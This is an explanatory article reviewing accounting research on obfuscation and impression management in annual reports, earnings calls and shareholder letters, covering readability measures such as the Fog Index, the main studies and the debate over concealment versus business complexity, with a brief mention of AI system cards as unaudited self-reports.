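# Obfuscation and impression management in corporate reports, and whether AI system cards show the same signs

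## What are obfuscation and impression management, and why would a company practise them?

Companies listed on a stock exchange must publish their results, and much of what they publish is prose. Since the late 1970s, accounting researchers have asked whether managers use that prose to soften bad news. Obfuscation is writing that makes unwelcome information harder to find or understand, without necessarily stating anything false. It is one form of impression management, which means choosing what to say, and how, so that readers think better of the company than the facts support. Another form is picking a flattering year for comparison. Accounting researchers took the term "impression management" from social psychology, where it describes how people present themselves so that others think well of them, and applied it to organisations.

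The energy company Enron is a well-known example. Its letter to shareholders for 2000, the last before its collapse, called the year "a success by any measure" and reported record net income of $1.3 billion. As Brennan and Merkl-Davies point out in *Accounting Narratives and Impression Management*, that amount does not appear in the audited income statement. It corresponds to an unaudited $1,266 million, which Enron labelled "net income before items impacting comparability". Enron is an extreme case because it was also committing fraud, but a company can put its preferred profit figure in the letter and leave the official one to the accounts without committing fraud.

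### The documents, and who checks them

Most of this research concerns the 10-K, the annual report that US listed companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. An outside auditor examines the financial statements and the notes that explain them. Managers write the rest with a good deal of freedom. The best-studied part of the rest is the management discussion, in which managers explain results and prospects. Auditors at most check it for consistency with the audited figures. *Discretionary Disclosure Strategies in Corporate Narratives* (Merkl-Davies and Brennan, 2007) notes that an SEC rule forbids untrue statements and misleading omissions, but wording, order and emphasis remain largely the company's choice.

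Annual reports are long. Li (2006), in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, measured more than 55,000 10-Ks from 1994 to 2004. Excluding tables, the median filing had about 23,000 words, the median management discussion 3,300 and the median set of notes 6,100.

Companies also address investors outside the 10-K, in communications the audit does not cover. The chairman or chief executive signs a shareholder letter, which usually opens the glossier annual report. Companies announce earnings in a press release, often before the full report is out. On an earnings call, managers present quarterly results to analysts. *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures* (Arnold, 2018) distinguishes the prepared presentation from the unscripted discussion that follows, where managers have less control over the subject.

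The system card is a newer kind of report, which an AI developer publishes with a model to describe the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. It is mostly the developer's account of its own product, and it has no core of audited statements that readers could check the prose against.

### Why costly information reaches prices late

A loss that managers describe obscurely in the discussion still appears in the income statement. Under Eugene Fama's 1970 version of the efficient markets hypothesis, the obscure wording would be pointless because market prices fully reflect all publicly available information. The loss would move the share price by the same amount whether it appeared in a headline or a footnote. *The "incomplete revelation hypothesis" and financial reporting* (Bloomfield, 2002) proposed instead that the harder a statistic is to extract from public data, the less completely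 market prices reflect it.

To use a piece of information in a corporate report, an investor has to learn that it exists, extract it from the document, and work out what it means for the company's value. Each step takes time, skill or money, and *Disclosure Processing Costs, Investors' Information Choice, and Equity Market Outcomes* (Blankespoor, deHaan and Marinovic, 2019) calls the total the processing cost. This cost was plainly large when Fama wrote, because filings took up to 18 business days to travel from the SEC's mail room to its reading room, where a visitor had 30 minutes with one of two paper copies. The SEC introduced EDGAR, its online filing database, in 1994 to address such costs, according to *Real Effects of Information Processing Costs* (Hwang, Kim and Laux). Online access makes a report easier to find but does little to make it easier to interpret.

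Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and a footnote in its report implies that they are worth $96, but working that out takes $20,000 of an analyst's time. If the price dropped to $96 the moment the report came out, nobody could earn that money back by selling early, so nobody would do the work and nothing would push the price down. The price therefore has to stop short for a while, at $98 say, so that the people who read the footnote can profit from the remaining gap. (The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made this argument in 1980 about private information.) If the work cost $200,000 instead, fewer investors would do it, or they would do it less thoroughly. More of the bad news would stay out of the price at first, and the price would drift down later as the same information turned up in cheaper forms. Bloomfield derived the hypothesis from models with rational investors,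 who leave a footnote unread because reading it would cost more than it would earn.

Managers therefore have a motive to make bad news hard to extract, since the share price then falls less, or later. Even a delay can be useful. According to Blankespoor and colleagues, it might give good news time to arrive and offset the bad, give managers time to sell their own shares, make the price fall more gradually and so make a lawsuit less likely, and reduce the press coverage that damages careers. By the same logic, we would expect managers to make good news as easy to read as they can.

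Obfuscation has limits. The annual report gives the year's earnings in detail, so, as Li observed, unclear prose can do little to hide a bad year that has just ended. It should work better for hiding facts that bear on the company's future, for instance that this year's profit came from a one-off gain. Investors may also respond to unclear writing. When prices reflect less information, investors can make more money by reading reports, and Blankespoor and colleagues infer from one theoretical model that this could attract enough extra readers to make prices more informative than before. Anyone can also see that a report is hard to read, even without understanding it, and draw a conclusion from that.

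### A model in which good news is hard to read too

Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, built a formal model in which investors draw exactly that kind of conclusion. A manager privately learns y, the company's expected value, and must report on it. (Staying quiet would hardly help, since audiences tend to treat silence as bad news.) A fraction χ of investors are sophisticated and can follow complex text; the others understand only simple text. The manager wants the highest possible share price, which is an average of what the two groups believe:

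price = χ × (sophisticated investors' estimate of y) + (1 − χ) × (other investors' estimate of y)

She can write three kinds of report. A simple report is accessible to everyone but loses detail, so it reveals y only with probability ρS. A complex informative report reveals y to every sophisticated investor and nothing to anyone else. An obfuscated report looks as complex but is largely padding. Sophisticated investors learn y from it with probability ρO, and the others learn nothing. All investors can tell whether a report is simple or complex, but only sophisticated investors can tell whether a complex report is informative or obfuscated.

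Aghamolla and Smith concentrate on the case where complexity is useful, so that a random investor is most likely to learn y from the complex informative report, less likely from the simple one and least likely from the obfuscated one (χ > ρS > χρO). In one illustration, half of investors are sophisticated (χ = 0.5) and ρS and ρO are both 0.3, so the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15. Finally, some managers have no choice about how they write, because of regulation or because they are bad at explaining things, so investors can never be sure why a report is difficult.

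The main prediction is that the manager's writing depends on two cut-off values of y. She obfuscates below the lower one, writes simply between the two, and publishes complex, informative text above the upper one. She writes difficult prose about very good news because she wants the strongest possible reaction, and about very bad news because she wants the weakest. A manager with moderately bad news would also like a muted reaction, and obfuscation would mute it most. But investors know that managers with terrible news obfuscate, and sophisticated investors would recognise the padding and mark her company down along with the worst, so she does better by writing plainly.

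Plain writing can therefore be a bad sign. The model always has an equilibrium in which managers who have a choice write simply only when their news is worse than average. In this equilibrium, the share price falls on average after a simple report and rises after a complex one. When simple text conveys nearly as much information as complex text, there is also a second equilibrium, in which complex reports lower the price.

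Aghamolla and Smith found the U-shape in quarterly data from 1994 to 2019, using the share-price reaction to each earnings announcement to measure how good or bad the news was. One of their measures of complexity was the Fog Index, which is 0.4 times the sum of the average number of words per sentence and the percentage of words with three or more syllables. They noticed the pattern first and built their model to explain it, so the data don't independently test the model. The differences are also small. When the announcements are sorted into ten groups from worst news to best, the groups' average Fog scores differ by at most about 0.2 points. Even so, a study that tests only whether text gets steadily harder to read as news gets worse could miss the complexity that accompanies very good news.

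### Seven strategies

Merkl-Davies and Brennan grouped the studies they reviewed by seven impression management strategies. Managers use difficult prose and rhetoric to obscure bad news, and they use theme, layout, comparisons and the choice of earnings number to emphasise good news. The seventh strategy, attribution, concerns who gets the credit or the blame.

| Strategy | What the writer does | Invented example |
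|---|---|---|
| Reading ease | Wraps bad news in long words and sentences | "Segmental profitability experienced volumetric attenuation." (We sold less and earned less.) |
| Rhetoric | Uses euphemism and other persuasive phrasing | "We said goodbye to 400 members of our family." (We dismissed 400 workers.) |
| Theme | Gives good news more words than bad | "Record orders, a thriving new range and delighted customers outweighed one plant closure." |
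| Layout and order | Puts good news first, in bold, or in twice | A bold headline reads "Sales up 6%"; the loss appears on page 14. |
| Performance comparison | Picks a weak benchmark | "Profit has risen 40% since 2020." (It fell this year.) |
| Choice of earnings number | Picks the most flattering profit figure | "Adjusted profit reached $50 million." (The audited accounts show a loss.) |
| Attribution | Takes credit for success and blames circumstances for failure | "Our strategy drove growth in Asia; bad weather held back Europe." |

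Numerical strategies are the easiest to detect, because the figures a company chose not to highlight are usually still in its accounts. Brennan and Merkl-Davies describe a press release in which a company announced that trading profit had risen 19.2 percent to £373.2 million. Its audited profit and loss account contained ten profit figures, and the company had picked the second largest, possibly because the largest had grown by only 16.8 percent. A 2006 study of 172 British and Spanish press releases, summarised by Merkl-Davies and Brennan, found that companies also attached comparisons mainly to positive amounts, which made up 1,020 of the 1,109 amounts compared. This does not prove bias on its own, because a company that has had a good year has more good numbers to compare.

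The scheme does not cover graphs and pictures, which Merkl-Davies and Brennan left out of their review, or the timing of bad news.

### Four readings of the same letter

In the last example in the table, managers credit strategy for the results in Asia and blame the weather for those in Europe. They may be slanting the letter on purpose, because they know more than shareholders do and their pay rises with the share price. They may believe every word, in which case the slant is self-deception, which Brennan and Merkl-Davies call hubris. They may be engaged in retrospective sense-making, because an annual report requires them to account for the year and so they assign causes to things that had no obvious cause at the time. Or the weather may really have been bad, and the letter gives shareholders useful extra information.

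Researchers who think managers deliberately bias their reports and those who think managers provide useful information disagree mainly about how quickly investors see through a slant. If investors are slow to notice, the slant raises the share price and rewards the manager. If they notice at once, it only raises the company's cost of capital and harms the manager's reputation, so managers have no reason to try it and their positive language must be informative. Merkl-Davies and Brennan found that researchers tended to assume one explanation from the start, often without discussing it. American researchers mostly assumed that managers were providing useful information, while researchers elsewhere mostly assumed impression management. Only eight studies, all American, had effectively distinguished the two. In a later chapter, Merkl-Davies and Brennan judged that studies testing both explanations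 favour impression management, which is some evidence for it, though from a small number of studies.

The readings lead to different predictions. If managers' optimism carries information, later results should support it. In one study of earnings calls, neither analysts' opinions nor the companies' later performance supported managers' optimism about the future. It is harder to tell whether managers are lying or deluding themselves. Two studies, from 1983 and 1994, examined managers' trades in their own companies' shares and found that managers tended to sell after self-serving letters. Merkl-Davies and Brennan reasonably take this as evidence of intent, since a manager who believed the letter would have kept the shares, but executives also sell for many other reasons. The same reviewers doubt that difficult reports are simply the work of bad writers, because listed companies can afford good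 ones. However, cautious lawyers may also make reports difficult to read.

### How a typical study works, and why it cannot show intent

Most of the evidence comes from regressions. A researcher collects thousands of reports, runs a program that scores each one for difficulty or tone, and matches the scores to the companies' results. The regression then finds the weights that best fit an equation such as:

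Fog Index = a + b × earnings + c × company size + d × volatility + … + residual

Size and volatility are control variables, which are other features of a company that might affect its prose and that the researcher wants to hold constant. Li, who found that companies with lower earnings filed 10-Ks that were longer and harder to read, also controlled for factors including company age, the number of business segments, mergers, share issues and one-off items.

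Suppose the weight b, called a coefficient, is estimated at −0.5, with earnings measured as a share of the company's assets. A company that earns 10 percent on its assets should then score 0.05 lower on the Fog Index than an otherwise similar company that earns nothing. This difference is tiny, equivalent to about one word fewer in every eight sentences.

A t-statistic is the coefficient divided by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance from sample to sample. If the standard error here is 0.1, the t-statistic is −5. Researchers usually treat a t-statistic above about 2 or below about −2 as unlikely to be due to chance. A large t-statistic doesn't necessarily mean a large effect, because with 50,000 reports, an effect as small as one word in eight sentences can produce a large t-statistic.

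The residual is the part of a report's Fog score that the equation fails to predict. If the equation predicts a score of 19.2 and the report scores 21, the residual is 1.8. Li's control variables together explained only about 8 percent of the variation in the Fog Index, and half of that 8 percent came from differences between industries. The residual therefore contains nearly all the variation, including house style and measurement error as well as any manipulation.

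A link between earnings and reading difficulty is ambiguous in the same way. Companies in trouble close plants, renegotiate loans and write off goodwill (the premium they once paid for businesses they bought), all of which take more explaining than a quiet, profitable year. Bloomfield (2008), in *Discussion of "Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence"*, considered explanations like this for Li's correlation. Li had assumed that any link remaining after the controls was strategic, but conceded in a footnote that the design could not easily separate obfuscation from simple association. Controls account only for factors that researchers have measured. Even a perfect measure of complexity would leave the motive uncertain, since managers may leave a paragraph on write-offs dense simply because it matters little for the future.

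Blankespoor and colleagues write that "manager intent is unobservable", so researchers usually check whether the text changes when managers have something to gain. A 2000 study reviewed by Merkl-Davies and Brennan followed companies that were about to sell new shares. Before the sale, the companies made many more optimistic statements and slightly fewer pessimistic ones. Afterwards, their tone moved back towards neutral. This is stronger evidence of a motive than a correlation between the text and earnings, although companies also tend to raise money when they have something good to report.

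## Do companies with bad results write longer and harder reports?

In the United States, companies with bad results do write longer and harder reports, although the difference in difficulty is small. Researchers took decades to establish this because they mostly scored reports by hand and could score only a few. Li cites a 1994 review of 32 readability studies, most of them about annual reports, in which only two studies had samples slightly larger than 100. A 1986 study found no strong link between readability and profit, but a 1993 study found that profitable companies' reports were significantly easier to read than those of poor performers.

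Samples of this size were bound to give conflicting answers. The Fog scores of US annual reports have a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of about 1.4 points. If a researcher compares 60 profitable companies with 60 loss-making ones, chance alone will typically shift the gap between the two averages by about 0.26 points. Li later estimated the real gap at about 0.16 points, so a study of 120 companies would usually miss it and sometimes find a gap in the opposite direction. Detecting it reliably takes about 2,500 reports.

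### How Li measured 55,719 reports

Once the SEC had put filings online, a program could count their words and syllables. Li took US listed companies from the standard databases of share prices and accounts and downloaded the 10-Ks they filed between 1994 and 2004. Readability formulas don't work on columns of figures, so the program deleted tables, headings and any paragraph in which more than half the characters were not letters. Li then dropped filings with fewer than 3,000 words or 100 lines of remaining text, and companies whose operating profit or loss was larger than their total assets. This left 55,719 reports, each covering one company in one year. Li checked the program by counting words and syllables by hand in paragraphs from ten reports, and in most cases its results were within 5 percent of the hand counts.

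Li's first measure was the Fog Index. Suppose a report averages 25 words per sentence, and 20 percent of its words have three or more syllables. Its score is:

0.4 × (25 + 20) = 18

If the writer cuts the average sentence to 20 words and keeps the same vocabulary, the score falls to 16. The score is supposed to equal the years of formal education that a reader of average intelligence needs to follow the text on a first reading, so 18 means roughly a master's degree. By convention, 12 to 14 is ideal and 18 or above is "unreadable". Researchers dispute how well a formula based on word and sentence length measures how hard a financial document is to read.

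The second measure was the logarithm of the number of words. A few very long filings pulled the average up to about 31,000 words, compared with a median of 23,000, and using logarithms keeps those filings from dominating the results. It also turns differences into proportions, so a gap of 0.1 log points means that one report is about 10 percent longer than another.

The average 10-K had a Fog score of 19.4. Li also scored the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorials from June 2005, which averaged 15.2. The management discussion was easier to read than the full report, averaging 18.2, and the notes averaged 19.0. Half of all reports scored between 18.4 and 20.2, so nearly all the comparisons in this research are between hard texts. Insurers' reports were among the hardest to read and airlines' among the easiest.

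### How much difference a loss makes

Li compared loss-making companies with profitable ones of similar size, age, volatility and so on, in the same industry and year.

| Part of the 10-K | Extra Fog points for loss-makers | Extra words for loss-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole report | 0.16 | 20% |
| Management discussion | 0.63 | 10% |
| Notes to the accounts | 0.04 (could be chance) | 20% |

The Fog difference for the whole report is 0.163 points. If vocabulary stays the same, this amounts to two extra words in every five sentences, which no reader would notice. The difference in length is 0.184 log points, or about 20 percent. If a profitable company's report has 23,000 words, a comparable loss-maker's has about 4,600 more. Li called both differences small. That is fair for Fog but less so for length, since 4,600 words is longer than a typical management discussion.

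The size of the profit also matters little. A company at the 75th percentile of earnings makes 11 percent on its assets, and one at the 25th percentile roughly breaks even, but the first company's report scores only about 0.05 Fog points lower. When Li added earnings to the equation that predicts Fog from a company's other characteristics, the equation still explained 8 percent of the variation. An investor can therefore learn almost nothing from a report's Fog score alone about whether the company had a bad year.

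The differences between sections are more informative. Sentences in the management discussion are about one and a half words longer when a company makes a loss. Managers have more freedom in this section than in the notes, so we would expect any obfuscation to appear here. But when a company makes a loss, the notes grow proportionally about twice as much as the management discussion. Li suspected that managers use long notes to deter investors from reading them. However, accounting rules determine much of what the notes contain, so the extra words could equally be disclosures required of a company in trouble.

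Li also compared each company with itself a year earlier, which removes the effect of a permanently wordy house style. Companies change enough from year to year to make this a useful test. Only about 45 percent of those in the fifth with the highest Fog scores one year were still there the next. When earnings rose, companies' Fog scores fell by about 0.09 points and their reports became about 5 percent shorter, relative to companies whose earnings fell. The management discussion became slightly easier to read when earnings rose, but its length barely changed.

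These estimates come from Li's draft of September 2006. The published version of 2008, in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, has the same main results, though individual figures may differ. The University of Michigan, where Li worked, announced the study less cautiously. Its announcement, *Firms with hard-to-read annual reports have lower earnings*, begins by saying that some annual reports are difficult to read because "they're hiding something". The estimate of two words in every five sentences is weak support for that claim, but Li's second result supports it better.

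### Hard-to-read profits fade sooner

A company that earns $10 million more than usual may have found new customers who will come back next year, or it may have sold a building. The accounts report both as profit. Researchers call the share of this year's earnings that tends to recur next year their persistence, and they estimate it by regressing next year's earnings on this year's. Li let persistence vary with the difficulty of the report:

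next year's earnings = a + (b + d × Fog) × this year's earnings + …

Among profitable companies, Li estimated d at −0.028, so persistence is 0.028 lower for each additional Fog point. If two similar companies each earn an extra $10 million, and one has a Fog score of 18.4 and the other 20.2, about $0.5 million less of the extra profit should recur at the second company next year, and about $0.7 million less the year after. Profits were also less persistent at companies with longer reports, to about the same extent.

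This effect is much larger than the first. It is about as strong as the effect of accruals, the part of profit that a company has recorded but not yet received in cash. Researchers had known since 1996 that large accruals are a sign that earnings may not last.

It is also better evidence of concealment, because dense prose can hide that a profit is temporary more easily than it can hide a loss. The accounts don't show how much of this year's profit will recur, but managers often have a good idea.

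The result also weakens the objection that bad news takes longer to explain, because all these companies reported profits. But a profit that depends on an unusual event may need a complicated explanation too. Li therefore repeated the test on companies with no "special items", the unusual gains and losses that accountants record separately, and got similar results. Li also found the pattern among companies with at least ten years of data, after allowing for each company's permanent characteristics.

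The link between Fog and fading profits was stronger at companies where executives held more unexercised stock options. These options are worth more when the share price is high, so this is what we would expect if some executives were trying to keep the price up. Li found a further sign in the management discussion, where a higher share of causal words such as "because" was associated with profits that faded sooner.

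Li's results for losses did not fit the theory. If managers obscure losses they expect to continue and clearly explain those they expect to end soon, losses in harder-to-read reports should last longer. Li found no such pattern in Fog scores. The only clear result for length was the opposite of the prediction, as losses in longer reports were less likely to persist two years later.

Li also found no evidence that managers benefited from difficult prose. If it had hidden from investors that profits were temporary, share prices should have fallen later, as the truth came out. But neither a report's Fog score nor its length predicted share returns over the following one to four years, and Li wrote that the benefit to managers "remains a puzzle". Investors may have realized that the profits were temporary despite the prose, or the mispricing may have been too small for this test to detect.

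### Companies that narrowly beat last year's profit

To test the innocent explanation Bloomfield raised, a researcher needs companies that report good news but whose managers still have something to hide.

Lo, Ramos and Rogo (2017), in *Earnings management and annual report readability*, looked for such companies among those that had beaten the previous year's profit. Earnings management means using the judgement that accounting rules allow to reach a desired profit. Suppose a company earned $50 million last year and is heading for $49 million this year. Its managers raise their estimate of how much customers will pay of their overdue bills, which adds $1.5 million, and the company reports $50.5 million. If good news is easier to describe, this small improvement on paper should make the management discussion slightly clearer than last year's.

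Lo and colleagues found, as they had predicted, that the companies most likely to have managed their earnings to beat the previous year had more complex management discussions, even though reports generally become easier to read as earnings rise. They concluded that obfuscation contributes to complexity.

This is the most direct evidence so far that some difficult prose is deliberate, because these companies reported good news but had a reason to obscure how they achieved it. The evidence has two weaknesses. Researchers cannot see which companies managed their earnings, so they have to infer it from the accounts. Also, some ways of propping up profit, such as selling a building in December, create a transaction that an honest writer would also have to explain.

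### Other countries and later years

The largest test outside the United States supports only half of Li's first result. *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting* (Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2014) covers 87,608 English-language annual reports from 42 countries between 1998 and 2011. The average Fog score was 19.5, almost the same as in Li's American sample. Loss-making companies' reports were again harder to read, by 0.09 Fog points, but the difference shrank to 0.04 when Lang and Stice-Lawrence compared each company with itself in other years.

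Their equation also includes profitability, so these figures measure only what a loss adds to the effect of low earnings. With both effects included, a company that loses 5 percent on its assets scores about 0.11 points higher than one that earns 5 percent, which is still less than Li's 0.16.

In the international sample, loss-makers' reports were about 2 percent shorter than those of profitable companies, and when each company was compared with itself, losses had no detectable effect on length. Lang and Stice-Lawrence measured length without boilerplate, but they reached the same conclusions using the whole document. The 20 percent difference in Li's data may therefore be specific to the United States, perhaps because of what its rules require a struggling company to disclose. Accounting rules can have an effect of that size. When companies in the sample switched to International Financial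 Reporting Standards, the rules that many countries outside the United States use, their reports grew by about 19 percent. Their Fog scores rose by 0.16 points, a change in difficulty about four times as large as the one from a loss.

*Reading between the lines of accounting narratives* (Grabiński and Wójtowicz, 2026) found a stronger link in 2,228 letters to shareholders, which companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange had published in Polish for the years 2015 to 2024. It counted only words of at least four syllables as complex, because Polish words tend to be long. Before the pandemic, letters from companies that earned 10 percentage points more on their assets scored 0.34 points lower. The corresponding difference in Li's data is about 0.05 points for the whole 10-K and 0.17 for the management discussion. Managers have more freedom in a letter than in a 10-K, which may explain part of the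 gap. Results were similar when a score that predicts bankruptcy was used instead of profitability.

From 2020 the Polish effect fell by about two-thirds, to 0.10 points. Grabiński and Wójtowicz suggest that the pandemic made audiences less sensitive to bad news, but they did not test this. They also did not compare each company with itself, so a company that is usually unprofitable and long-winded could contribute up to ten letters that support the hypothesis. When Lang and Stice-Lawrence made that comparison in the international data, the effect of a loss shrank by more than half.

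Studies of narrower topics have reached different conclusions. *The Fog index in accounting research* (Efretuei and Hussainey, 2023) reviews 126 articles from 2008 to 2020. In one, managers seemed to adjust what they wrote about research and development to inform investors, while their passages about earnings showed signs of obfuscation. Another found that companies with highly paid chief executives explained the pay less readably. A third found no opportunism in notes about tax.

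Management discussions have become harder to read for profitable and unprofitable companies alike. In *Lost in the fog*, Lesmy, Muchnik and Mugerman (2025) scored nearly 200,000 of them from a 26-year period and found that the schooling a reader needs rose by almost a month every year, despite a temporary fall in Fog scores after the SEC's plain-English rule of 1998. Most of the other financial texts they examined became easier to read, although the *Wall Street Journal* also became harder to read, at a slower rate. In Li's data, a loss made the management discussion harder to read by about as much as eight years of this average increase would.

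## Does difficult text show concealment or a complicated business?

Bloomfield weighed several explanations for Li's results, and later researchers have found it hardest to rule out that companies in trouble have more to explain. Efretuei and Hussainey regard distinguishing a complicated business from obscure writing as the main challenge in using the Fog Index.

### Events and lawyers

If unusual events make reports difficult, companies with more of them should write harder reports. In Li's data, companies with larger negative special items did file reports that were harder to read. Li controlled for the size of these items, but size is a crude measure of how much explanation they need. A $10 million charge may take one line to explain, or several pages if it settles lawsuits in three countries, and the equation treats both the same.

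The innocent explanation works better for losses than for profits. One-off charges need a lot of explaining in the year they occur and then disappear, which would explain Li's finding that losses in longer reports were less likely to persist. The innocent explanation less easily explains why profits faded at companies with difficult reports, or why Lo and colleagues found a link between complex management discussions and earnings management.

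Legal caution is harder to classify. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Puzzling on purpose*, the finance researcher Mark Humphery-Jenner argues that an opaque report can be read in more than one way, which makes it harder for a shareholder who sues to prove it wrong. Companies with bad news have more reason to expect lawsuits, so their managers might write obscurely on purpose without expecting to fool the market. That would help explain why Li found no sign that difficult prose propped up share prices.

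### Why 10-Ks doubled in length

Regulators also influence how much companies write. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) examined 75,991 annual reports from 10,452 companies. The median report grew from 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013, which takes more than three hours to read at 250 words a minute.

Dyer and colleagues used a topic model called Latent Dirichlet Allocation to find out what companies had added. The model finds words that tend to occur together across a large set of documents, such as "pension", "retirement" and "actuarial", and treats each cluster as a topic. It then estimates how much of each report belongs to each topic, wherever the passages appear. It produces only lists of words and proportions, so the researchers read sample paragraphs and named the topics themselves.

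Three of the 150 topics accounted for virtually all the growth: fair value and impairment (what assets are worth now and how far companies have written them down), internal controls (a company's checks against errors and fraud in its accounts), and risk factors. Each topic grew sharply when a new requirement on it took effect. A company's size, complexity, lawsuits and one-off events helped predict whether it wrote more than other companies, but changes in these did not explain the growth over time.

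The reports also became more repetitive, reused more of the previous year's text and contained more boilerplate, standard wording that could appear unchanged in many companies' documents. They gave fewer names, dates and other specific details, and fewer numbers relative to words. The three growing topics contributed significantly to these changes. Companies discussed them at length in five major sections of the report, so a reader could find the same write-down in the notes, the risk factors and the management discussion. Companies often responded with generic text when a new requirement hardly applied to them, although they tailored their discussion of fair values more.

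Length is therefore a poor sign of concealment when reports come from different years. Li compared companies within the same year, so the trend does not undermine the finding that loss-makers write more. Most of the new requirements also came after Li's sample ended in 2004. But older rules probably account for some of a loss-maker's extra words, since Dyer and colleagues confirmed that text on fair value and impairment is associated with special items. The rules seldom dictate wording, however, so managers could still have written those passages more clearly.

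### What the Fog Index counts

Another criticism is that the Fog Index barely measures difficulty for the people who read 10-Ks. Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, found that most of the long words in these filings are common business vocabulary, such as "company", "operations" and "management". No investor has to look these up. Two invented sentences show how far the score can go wrong:

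- "Company management reviews operations annually." Four of the five words have at least three syllables, so the score is 0.4 × (5 + 80) = 34.
- "The put's strike resets if the peg slips." None of the eight words has three syllables, so the score is 0.4 × (8 + 0) = 3.2.

Anyone can understand the first sentence, but a reader of the second has to know that a put is an option to sell, that its strike is the agreed price and that a peg is a fixed exchange rate.

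Loughran and McDonald accept sentence length as a reasonable measure of difficulty, but it is hard to measure in a filing. Headings and table entries often have no full stop, while "U.S.A." and "21.5%" contain full stops that do not end a sentence. For *The Primacy of Numbers in Financial and Accounting Disclosures*, Siano and Wysocki (2019) wrote a program with safeguards against such errors, but it still could not reliably locate the management discussion in roughly 10 to 20 percent of filings. When they checked its identification of long words by hand in 30 management discussions, it was 85 percent accurate. Random errors like these mostly make real differences harder to detect, but systematic errors can create false differences, for instance if troubled companies use more bulleted lists and a program counts each list as one very long sentence.

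Loughran and McDonald instead proposed measuring readability by the size of the file that a company submits to EDGAR. They define readability as the effective communication of information that matters for a company's value, so they judged the measure by what happened after the filing. Larger files preceded more volatile share prices, more disagreement among analysts and larger earnings surprises. File size is also easy to look up, and every researcher will get the same number.

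But pictures and formatting code can make a file larger without changing a word, and a complicated company will submit a larger file for honest reasons. Loughran and McDonald reported that their result did not seem to be simply a by-product of company complexity, but, like Li, they were relying on control variables. They also did not expect file size to work well for other documents, such as press releases and news articles. In a later review, *Textual Analysis in Finance* (2021), they questioned what any readability score measures and proposed measuring complexity instead. That might make the scores easier to interpret, but it would not show why a particular report is complex.

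The Bog Index, which Samuel Bonsall and colleagues introduced to accounting research in 2017, deals more directly with the problem of familiar long words. It comes from StyleWriter, a commercial editing program that rates words by familiarity instead of syllable count and penalises habits that plain-English guides discourage, such as passive verbs. It measures the difficulty of prose better than the Fog index does, but a high score on either could come from an attempt to conceal something or from a complicated business.

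### Fewer numbers, longer words

Researchers usually delete the numbers from a report before scoring it, although many investors look for the numbers first. Siano and Wysocki suspected that this distorted the scores, because a sentence such as "sales fell 6% to $41 million" has little room for long abstract words. They first tested this on 1,095 *Wall Street Journal* articles about the economy, whose writers had no company's results to defend. Sentences with numbers were about one word longer than those without, but they contained fewer long words, and their Fog scores averaged almost 4 points lower.

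Siano and Wysocki then examined the management discussions in 77,144 10-Ks from 1994 to 2017. They counted a number only if it had a dollar sign, a percent sign or a word such as "million" attached, and divided the count by the number of words. The correlation between this ratio and the Fog Index was −0.446. Squaring it gives about 0.2, so the prevalence of numbers alone accounts for about a fifth of the variation in Fog scores.

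The link Li had found between profit and readability also appeared in these data. A company that earned 10 percent on its assets scored about 0.08 Fog points lower than a similar company that broke even. When Siano and Wysocki adjusted for how often numbers appeared in the text, this small difference shrank a great deal, and in some versions of the test it was not statistically significant. Results with the Bog Index were much the same. In about 20,000 quarterly reports from 1987 to 1993, which companies had filed electronically before EDGAR, the link between profit and Fog was no longer significant after the same adjustment. Profitable companies used more numbers in those reports, even after adjusting for Fog.

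Managers may still be obscuring bad results. Suppose a manager would normally write that revenue fell 12 percent, but after a bad year writes that "challenging conditions adversely affected revenue". The second version uses longer words and leaves out the number. If a researcher compares only reports with the same prevalence of numbers, the comparison removes the effect of leaving out the number, which is what obscured the result.

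Some executives seem to make that choice. Zhou (2016), in *Good News in Numbers*, found that executives on earnings calls used a lower proportion of numbers when performance was poor, and were more likely to talk up their performance when they used fewer numbers. Zhou concluded that they were using vaguer language to obscure the results. There is also an innocent explanation, since a company in trouble may not yet know what a lawsuit or a closure will cost. Siano and Wysocki leave open whether numbers lead to simpler language or whether managers' unobserved aims influence both. In either case, checking which figures are missing is a better way to look for concealment than counting syllables.

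### Splitting a manager's Fog score in two

Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), whose study Arnold summarised, used analysts' questions on earnings calls to divide the complexity of managers' language into a part that informs and a part that obscures. Analysts want answers, so they have little reason to be obscure, but they have to use whatever technical terms the business requires. A manager's complicated answers therefore probably reflect the business if the analysts' questions are complicated too. If the questions are simple, the manager may be hiding something.

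Bushee, Gow and Taylor used 60,172 quarterly calls from 2002 to 2011. They calculated separate Fog scores for the managers' presentation, the managers' answers and the analysts' language. For the presentation and again for the answers, they then estimated an equation of this form:

manager's Fog = a + b × analysts' Fog + c × company size + d × acquisitions + … + residual

The other variables measure other things that make a business harder to explain, including research spending, volatile cash flows, goodwill write-offs and restructuring costs. The equation uses these variables and the analysts' language to predict how complex the manager's language should be. The predicted score is the information component, and the residual, which is the actual score minus the predicted one, is the obfuscation component.

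Suppose two managers give answers that both score 15. The first runs a drug company and takes questions about clinical trials and currency hedging, so the equation predicts a score of 14.5 and the remaining 0.5 points count as obfuscation. The second runs a chain of car washes and gets simple questions, so the predicted score is 12.5 and 2.5 points count as obfuscation. A manager who speaks more plainly than predicted has a negative obfuscation component.

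A residual could contain anything the equation leaves out, so Bushee, Gow and Taylor needed to check that theirs measured obfuscation. They looked at information asymmetry, the extent to which some investors know more than others. Investors who fear that others know more are reluctant to trade, and each trade then moves the price further. They therefore used the economist Yakov Amihud's measure of illiquidity, which is roughly the percentage change in a share's price per dollar traded.

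Earlier research had found that complex language was associated with more information asymmetry. Bushee, Gow and Taylor split the score into two components and found that the information component was associated with less asymmetry and the obfuscation component with more. Arnold reports that, at median values, obfuscation accounted for a fall in liquidity of up to 12 percent, a much more noticeable effect than Li's two extra words in every five sentences. When companies performed badly, their managers' complex language generally contained both components, so Bloomfield's and Li's explanations can both be partly right, even about the same call.

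### Are analysts a fair benchmark?

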